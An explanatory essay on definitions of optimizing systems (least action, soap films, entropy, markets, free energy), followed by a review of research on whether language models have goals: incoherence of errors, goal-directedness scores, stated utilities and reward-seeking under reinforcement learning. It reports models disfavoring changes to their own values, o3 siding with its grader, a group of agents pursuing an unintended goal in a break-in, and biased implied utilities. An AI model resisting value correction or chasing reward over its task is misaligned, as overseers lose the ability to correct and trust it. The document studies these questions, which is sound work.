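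The actual path makes the action *stationary*, which means that a very small change to the path makes almost no difference to the action. The name "least action" is misleading because a stationary point need not be a minimum. Height, for example, is stationary at the bottom of a valley, but also at the middle of a mountain pass, which is the lowest point along the ridge and the highest point on the route over it.

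Suppose a puck slides without friction on a globe with a circumference of 40 cm, and reaches a point a quarter of the way round in one second. It can go 10 cm the short way or, at three times the speed, 30 cm the long way. Both paths obey the laws of motion. With no potential energy and a constant speed, the action is:

action = mass × distance² ÷ (2 × time)

The long path has nine times the action of the short one. Some nearby paths also have less action than the long path, because shifting it slightly to one side makes it shorter, just as a rubber band around the middle of a ball gets shorter as it slips off.

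The principle also describes a whole path, including its end, so the action doesn't improve as the puck moves. If someone pushes the puck, it follows a different path, with a stationary action between its own end points, and never returns to the old one. The principle therefore gives us no reason to call a planet's orbit an optimizing system.

### Soap films and entropy

A soap film is closer to the ball in the valley. Surface tension gives it an energy proportional to its area. The air and the liquid gradually absorb any energy of motion, so its total energy falls until the film is at rest. If we blow on the film gently, it bulges and then returns to its original shape.

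But a film at rest doesn't always have the smallest possible area. A film stretched between two rings with a radius of 5 cm forms a tube with a narrow waist. When the rings are more than about 5.3 cm apart, two flat discs, one in each ring, would have a smaller total area. The tube still survives until the rings are about 6.6 cm apart, because every small change would increase its area. There is also a second tube shape, with a narrower waist, whose area is stationary but not a minimum. In principle a film could balance there, but the slightest disturbance would move it away. A law that requires only a stationary area therefore allows the second tube, but a process that settles at a minimum does not end there.

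The growth of entropy passes the test for steady improvement but fails the test for a small target. A system's entropy is higher when more arrangements of its molecules look the same on a large scale. For example, ten molecules can be distributed between the two halves of a box in 1,024 ways. Only one of these puts them all on the left, while 252 put five on each side, so a gas that starts on the left will spread out.

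If the target is four to six molecules on the left, 672 of the 1,024 arrangements qualify, and reaching it scores only 0.6 bits on Yudkowsky's measure. With 1,000 molecules and a target of 450 to 550, the gas reaches the target more reliably, but the score falls to about 0.002 bits because over 99.8% of the arrangements qualify. Flint excluded the universe as a whole for the same reason.

Entropy is also only approximately a Lyapunov function. All ten molecules will be on the left again in about one of every thousand independent observations. For a large amount of gas, this is so unlikely that we can ignore it. But if we follow every molecule exactly, the laws of motion never shrink a set of possible states, so that description has no convergence.

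### What a market maximizes

Ferris and Wright point out that modern microeconomics assumes that each person and firm is optimizing. It doesn't follow that the market as a whole is. In a *competitive equilibrium*, each person does as well as they can at the current prices, and the supply of every good matches the demand. Economists have proved that the result is *Pareto efficient*, which means that nobody could be better off unless somebody else were worse off. The proof needs several assumptions:

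- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Everything people care about has a market, so nobody suffers from pollution that has no price.
- People know what they are buying.
- Everyone would always like a little more of something.

An efficient division can fall short of the greatest total well-being. Suppose Ann ends up with nine loaves and Ben with one because Ann owned nearly everything at the start. If each person's well-being is the square root of their number of loaves, the total is 3 + 1 = 4, whereas five loaves each would give about 4.47. The unequal division is still efficient because giving Ben any of Ann's loaves would make her worse off.

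The division maximizes a total in which Ann's well-being counts three times as much as Ben's. But we can find these weights only by working backwards from the result, and if Ben had started out rich, the weights would favour him. This is similar to the triviality problem, although the efficiency requirement still rules out some outcomes.

In a market for a single good, we can often measure the gains from trade in money. Suppose buyers would pay up to 10, 8, 5 and 3 for one unit each, and sellers have costs of 2, 4, 6 and 9. At a price of 5.5, two units change hands, for a total gain of (10 − 2) + (8 − 4) = 12. A third sale would reduce the total by 1, so 12 is the maximum. If making each unit also causes pollution that costs the neighbours 5, the total falls to 2. With only one sale it would have been 3, so the market no longer maximizes the total gain.

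None of this shows that a market will reach equilibrium. Suppose the price of a good rises when demand exceeds supply and falls when supply exceeds demand. If a higher price for any good always increases demand for all the others, prices get steadily closer to equilibrium, and their distance from it is a Lyapunov function. But in 1960 the economist Herbert Scarf described a market where this doesn't happen. Each of three traders owns a different good and wants equal amounts of that good and the next one, with the first good following the third. An equilibrium exists, but unless prices start there, they circle it forever, like the three variants of the gene.

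### The free energy principle

The neuroscientist Karl Friston's *free energy principle* is meant to cover anything that persists. It applies to a system that keeps a boundary between itself and its surroundings and stays within a characteristic range of states. According to the principle, we can describe such a system as if it were minimizing its *free energy*:

free energy = surprise + error in the system's implied beliefs

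Surprise is −log p, where p is the probability of the system's present condition, given the conditions it is usually in. The error is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. On this description, a system that keeps its free energy low stays in its usual conditions, and its internal states look like beliefs about the outside world. The active predictors that Levine describes come from the same line of thought.

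Consider a marble in a bowl on a shaking table. It spends most of its time near the middle, and its distance from there follows a bell curve. Its surprise is then:

surprise = constant + distance² ÷ (2 × variance)

When the marble is two standard deviations from the middle, its surprise is 2 nats above the minimum, and gravity tends to bring it back. Saying that the marble avoids surprise adds little to saying that it usually stays near the middle, because we worked out its surprise by observing where it usually is.

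López-Díaz and Gershenson object that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all fit descriptions of this kind. The description alone doesn't identify which of them produce their own boundaries or have to keep working to exist. They think it can be useful for modelling agents but can't explain what makes something an agent.

A defender could reply that the principle was never a test for agents, and could reserve the word "agent" for systems that choose actions by predicting their consequences. This would separate a person from a candle, but the distinction would then rest on prediction and choice rather than on minimizing free energy, which both do.

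### How the definitions classify eight cases

For each case, the table uses the target in brackets. "Small target" means the target is a small fraction of all conceivable states, counting each state equally. "Removal matters" means the target would be harder to reach without the supposed optimizer.

| Case | Small target | Recovers from disturbance | Removal matters | Goal is the best explanation | Searches internally | Why the definitions disagree |
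|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap (water stays in) | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | The cap blocks the water's way out but can't put spilled water back. |
| Ball in a valley, or soap film (rest at low energy) | Yes | Yes | No separate part to remove | No | No | It converges on a small target, but a simple mechanical rule explains how. |
| Planet in an ideal orbit (stays on that orbit) | Yes | No | No separate part to remove | No | No | It stays on the orbit only if nothing disturbs it. |
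| Gas in a sealed box (spreads evenly) | No | No, because the target is almost as large as the basin | No separate part to remove | No | No | They don't disagree. |
| Thermostat (room at 20°C) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Borderline | No | It corrects errors, but its rule is about as simple as the goal, and it compares no options. |
| Natural selection (well-adapted organisms) | Yes | Sometimes | Yes | No | No | It can produce very improbable adaptations, but it can also go in circles, and it tries variants without representing an objective. |
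| Competitive market (efficient allocation) | Yes, under the assumptions above | Sometimes | Usually | No | No | Prices may never settle, and the traders' own goals explain what happens. |
| Deep Blue (winning at chess) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | They don't disagree. |

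## Whether present AI models are optimizers with goals

Deep Blue's programmers gave it both a search procedure and an objective. Developers don't write a goal into a language model in this way. They first train it to predict text, then use reinforcement learning and other methods to make it follow instructions and complete tasks. Finding out whether the trained model has goals therefore requires experiments.

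### Whether models fail consistently

A system that competently pursues the wrong goal should keep failing in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested whether AI models fail like this or differently on each attempt. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. *Incoherence* is the variance divided by the mean squared error. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 12 has a mean squared error of 4, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 8 half the time and 12 the other half also has a mean squared error of 4, but its average is correct, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1.

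The researchers usually collected at least 30 attempts at each question. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family. The tasks were software repairs, multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

In the multiple-choice tests, the main measure compares probabilities by their Kullback–Leibler divergence, so a model that is consistently unsure oddly has an incoherence of 0. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 0.9 in half its attempts and 0.1 in the rest. Its average prediction is 50–50, which makes the bias term 1 bit and the variance about 0.74 bits, so its incoherence is 42%. A model that gave each option 0.5 every time would have the same bias term but no variance, so its incoherence would be 0.

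On every task, errors became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. One commenter called this obvious, because models make more haphazard mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason to expect them to pursue a wrong goal more consistently on those tasks. But among attempts at the same question, the longer ones were much more incoherent than the shorter ones and about as accurate, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation. Length itself may not be the cause either, since a long attempt may just be a sign that the model got confused. Giving the models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

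The effect of model size was less regular. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently on easy questions, but on the hardest ones inconsistency stayed flat or rose slightly with size, and the trend was noisy.

Averaging several answers reduces incoherence because it divides the variance by the number of answers without changing the bias. If bias² and variance are both 4, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 1 and the incoherence from 50% to 20%. An agent acting in the world often can't do this because it can't undo an action and try again.

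### Transformers that imitate an optimizer

Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to imitate a program that minimizes a quadratic function. The function forms a long valley that curves 50 times as sharply across as along. A version with two variables would be:

f(x, y) = ½(x² + 50y²)

At x = 10 and y = 1, the steepest way down is almost entirely in the y direction, though most of the distance to the minimum is in the x direction. The original program always takes the steepest way down, in steps of a fixed length. The transformers learned to write out the next step as a string of digits, given the current position. The researchers then let them continue from their own predictions.

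Larger transformers got closer to the minimum, and their bias shrank much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

That reading goes beyond the data. The critical essay *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* points out that the smaller networks' bias came from a lack of ability, not from a different goal. The networks may also have learned to copy downhill steps without representing the function, in which case they wouldn't be learned optimizers by Hubinger and colleagues' definition.

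### The measure-zero argument

Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to expect inconsistency. They argue that before reinforcement learning, language models are dynamical systems but not optimizers. A *dynamical system* is anything that moves from one state to the next by a rule, perhaps with some randomness. A language model is one because each word it generates is added to the text from which it generates the next. They add that the optimizers of any fixed loss (a function to minimize) have *measure zero* among dynamical systems, meaning they take up none of the space of possible systems, just as a line takes up none of the area of a page.

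The two categories aren't exclusive. The ball in the valley is a dynamical system and, by Flint's definition, an optimizing system too.

A simple family of systems shows what the argument does establish. Each follows the rule:

new x = a × x + b

If a is between −1 and 1, x always settles at b ÷ (1 − a). If the target is 3, the rules that settle at exactly 3 are those with b = 3(1 − a). These rules form a line, so they have measure zero. But if b can be anything from −10 to 10, about 1% of the rules settle within 0.1 of the target, and all of them settle somewhere. The measure is zero only because the argument is about settling at one exact target.

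Even close hits are very rare in large systems. If a system has 20 independent variables, and each has a 1% chance of settling in the right place, all 20 will do so in only one system in 10^40. This is a good reason not to expect a randomly chosen system to optimize anything in particular.

But nobody chooses language models at random. The critical essay quotes an answer from Claude Opus 4.5 pointing out that systems able to write grammatical English or do arithmetic also have measure zero. Training produces them anyway because it selects for those abilities.

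This objection doesn't refute the weaker claim that making a model into an optimizer takes effort. Hägele and colleagues say we shouldn't expect it to be easier than training in other properties. But AI companies are making that effort, because they want models that complete long tasks. The important question is whether training makes a model a competent optimizer before or after it instils the intended goal, and we can't answer it by pointing out that optimizers are rare among all possible systems.

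### What inconsistent errors reveal about goals

The essay's other main objection is that a model's incoherence, the share of its error due to variance, is little evidence of whether it pursues goals. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 has an incoherence of almost 1, but it rarely makes mistakes and could carry out a plan very reliably. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question has an incoherence of 0 and isn't pursuing anything. If a model hid a bad goal by behaving well in tests, the goal would add nothing to its measured bias.

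A commenter added that random behaviour is sometimes best. A good rock-paper-scissors player varies their moves unpredictably, and so would look inconsistent from one game to the next. This doesn't affect the study's main results, which come from tasks with definite right answers. It would matter for open-ended tasks, and Hägele and colleagues accept that they can't measure bias without a well-defined target.

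Another commenter defended the measure. Some people who worry about AI expect models to become very good at achieving things before they have the right goals. Such a model would know which action best served its wrong goal and would usually take it, so its failures should be consistent. Inconsistent failures are some evidence against this expectation. The argument is sound for failures that come from a model's goals, but models more often get science questions wrong because they don't know the answer.

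Hägele and colleagues accepted part of the criticism. They replied that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The measure doesn't cover how many errors a model makes, or whether the errors within one attempt are related. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated the implications for alignment, and said they would revise it. In the updated blog post, they call the relationship between intelligence and incoherence inconsistent, and describe the effect of length as their most robust finding.

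According to the post, the models were at the frontier in the summer of 2025, which makes them old by late 2026. Newer agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which they couldn't do if their steps kept undoing one another. In the Hugging Face break-in, hundreds of agents worked towards the same unintended goal. Somebody would have to repeat the study to find out what share of the newer models' errors is variance.

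### Whether models use the abilities they have

A model can fail at a task because it is incapable or because it doesn't try very hard. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result)

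One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Suppose random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16.5 cm, and a model that made full use of the same measuring ability would average 17 cm. The score is then 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75. A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has.

The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm tall, and each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For an 8 cm block the typical error is 0.8 cm, but averaging 16 measurements would reduce it to 0.2 cm. To estimate a model's ability, the researchers asked it only to find the height of one block and recorded its errors. They then ran 10,000 simulations of how well it would choose blocks with errors of that size. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, and building them despite random interference and irrelevant excerpts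 from Wikipedia.

They tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each task 30 times for each number of blocks. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and may have reached it.

The most common fault was taking too few measurements. Every model measured each block fewer times when the measuring was part of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

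The models ranked in roughly the same order for goal-directedness on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. The score also differs from performance. No model planned and built the two towers perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly for goal-directedness on that task.

Rajcic and Søgaard think this approach could in theory deal with awkward cases, such as their example of a stone that can't move. For the stone, however, the actual, random and best possible results are all the same, so the formula gives 0 ÷ 0, which avoids a misleading score but provides no score at all.

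A more practical problem is that a model may not use its full ability in the ability tests either. The researchers would then underestimate what it can do and overestimate how much of its ability it uses toward a goal. Everitt and colleagues also point out that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short or finish promptly. A model that stops after one measurement may be pursuing brevity or speed instead of the goal in its instructions.

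In their 2026 grid experiments with OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, Arghal and colleagues varied whether a key was useful to the model. When the model needed the key to open a door on the way to its goal, it succeeded in every run. The researchers then made the key useless by removing the door, much as in the cut-link test. The model picked up the key in only 17% of these runs, so it had mostly treated the key as a means.

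Even so, 75% of the model's mistaken moves were towards the useless key. On a grid with two equally short routes and a useless key on one of them, the model collected the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key. The key may not be a terminal value for the model. Keys usually matter in games and stories, so the model may have picked up a habit of collecting them from its training text.

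The researchers also recovered a rough map of the grid from the model's activations. The model's moves broadly fitted this map, so it may have made some of its errors because the map was wrong, not because it pursued the goal weakly.

### Whether stated preferences fit a utility function

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 models about their preferences without giving them a goal. They described 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, then showed each model pairs of outcomes and required it to name the one it preferred.

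A model may answer differently when someone asks again, so the researchers treated each outcome's utility as varying around an average μ with a variance σ²:

P(prefers x to y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ turns its input into a probability using the bell curve. If x and y have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, the model should choose x over y about 84% of the time. A computer searches for the averages and variances that best fit the answers.

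These utilities predicted larger models' choices more accurately than smaller models' choices. The largest models had circular preferences among three outcomes less than 1% of the time, while choosing by coin toss would produce them 25% of the time. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility.

Mazeika and colleagues looked for instrumental values by describing 20 situations, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. If a good ending is worth 10 and a bad one 0, a starting point with a 70% chance of the good ending should be worth 7. Larger models' preferences tended to fit this pattern more closely. The fit disappeared when the researchers substituted unrealistic probabilities, so the preferences seem to have depended on which endings usually follow from each starting point.

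Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have already emerged in AIs. Their evidence that the models answer coherently is strong. Their method averages over both orders of presentation, so a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent rather than inconsistent. But the larger models were more decisive, so such a bias can't explain the results.

The source of this coherence is less clear. A model that had learned what people or AI assistants usually say they prefer would also give coherent answers. The larger models had similar utilities, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. However, GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and no developer would want an assistant to say that. So the utilities reflect more than the opinions developers approve of, though this result could still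 come from patterns in the training text.

Showing that these preferences amount to goals is harder. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose the option with their highest utility more than 60% of the time. That is some evidence that the utilities guide choices, but the models were only describing what they would do. Most of the 500 outcomes are also beyond a model's control, and MacDermott and colleagues' measure can't exceed zero for an outcome the system can't affect.

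Larger models also tended to disfavor futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed. This resembles the preference for keeping one's goals that Bostrom predicted. Mazeika and colleagues say the finding doesn't show that present models actively resist changes to their values.

### Whether training makes models seek reward

Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argued against assuming that reinforcement learning gives a model the unintended goal of getting reward. Reward strengthens whatever calculations led to it. If a model earns reward by repairing a program, training makes it more likely to work that way again, whether it was thinking about the program, the user or the grader. Training can't strengthen thoughts about reward if the model never has them.

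Present language models may sometimes reason about reward from the start of reinforcement learning, because their training text includes plenty about graders and rewards. *Physics of RL* studies this case with a mathematical toy model in which a few attempts involve such reasoning from the beginning. Its hypothesis is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely.

To see why, suppose a developer spreads 10,000 training attempts over 100 environments. A habit that works in only one environment gets about 100 chances to earn reward, while the strategy of working out what the grader rewards could get up to 10,000. In the toy model, enough variety lets reward-seeking win even if it was very rare at first. If its starting probability is ten times lower, it needs about ten times as much variety.

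*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Teun van der Weij and co-authors, Apollo Research, December 2026) presents a more general theory called Trait Selection Decomposition. The framework measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, similar to how the Price equation describes natural selection. The paper verifies the framework in experiments with several training methods and models. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

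Varied training should also favour arithmetic and careful checking, which help in many environments even when the model doesn't think about reward. So neither theory implies that training always produces reward-seeking. Both fit Turner's argument quite well, since they treat reward-seeking as one trait that training may or may not strengthen.

The evidence from actual models is mixed. In the experiment that changed models' beliefs about their graders, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried to replicate this with Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This counts against the idea that reinforcement learning always makes models seek reward, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result, because Olmo's training was different and the method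 needs a lot of adjustment to work reliably.

### What each definition implies

By Yudkowsky's measure, present models can exert a lot of optimization, though the amount depends on the default they are compared with. Suppose a model gets a certain program to work in nine attempts out of ten, but did so only once in 1,000 attempts before reinforcement learning. If the default is the earlier model, each success represents about 10 bits of optimization, and the average over all attempts is about 9 bits. If the default is random strings of characters, each success might represent thousands of bits, most of which come from writing valid code at all.

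Flint's definition applies to the model together with whatever it is working on. A model that writes one answer and stops cannot recover from a disturbance. If it can run tests, read the error messages and try again, it may form an optimizing system together with the code and the tests. Everitt and colleagues tested a similar kind of recovery, using a tower that collapsed when it reached a certain height. Some models were much more likely to rebuild it than others. Such systems are also very easy to retarget, because changing one word of the instructions can be enough.

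Imagining the world without the model shows how much difference the model makes but, as with the liver, not what it is aiming at. The causal test of Kenton and colleagues is more informative. They attribute much of a trained system's agency to its training process, but a language model, unlike a thermostat, can often adapt at once if its prompt describes the new situation, as GPT-OSS-20B mostly did when the door disappeared.

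If goals are whatever best explains behaviour, models clearly have some goals while they work. The goal "get to the goal square" correctly predicted almost 99% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves in the grid with the key and the door. However, that goal came from the prompt and would have changed with it. The evidence for goals that persist across prompts is weaker and comes mainly from stated preferences and o3's shift towards its grader.

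Researchers have found planning inside some networks, and a model also searches when it writes out several plans and compares them. It is harder to establish that a model represents an objective of its own. If its only objective is the user's request, the model may be an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition for as long as the request is in its context.

None of these experiments identifies a terminal value. A model that repairs a program might value the working program, the user's satisfaction or the grader's approval, or it might value nothing beyond the task as described. A researcher could begin to distinguish these possibilities by telling the model halfway through that the user no longer needs the program and seeing whether it continues.
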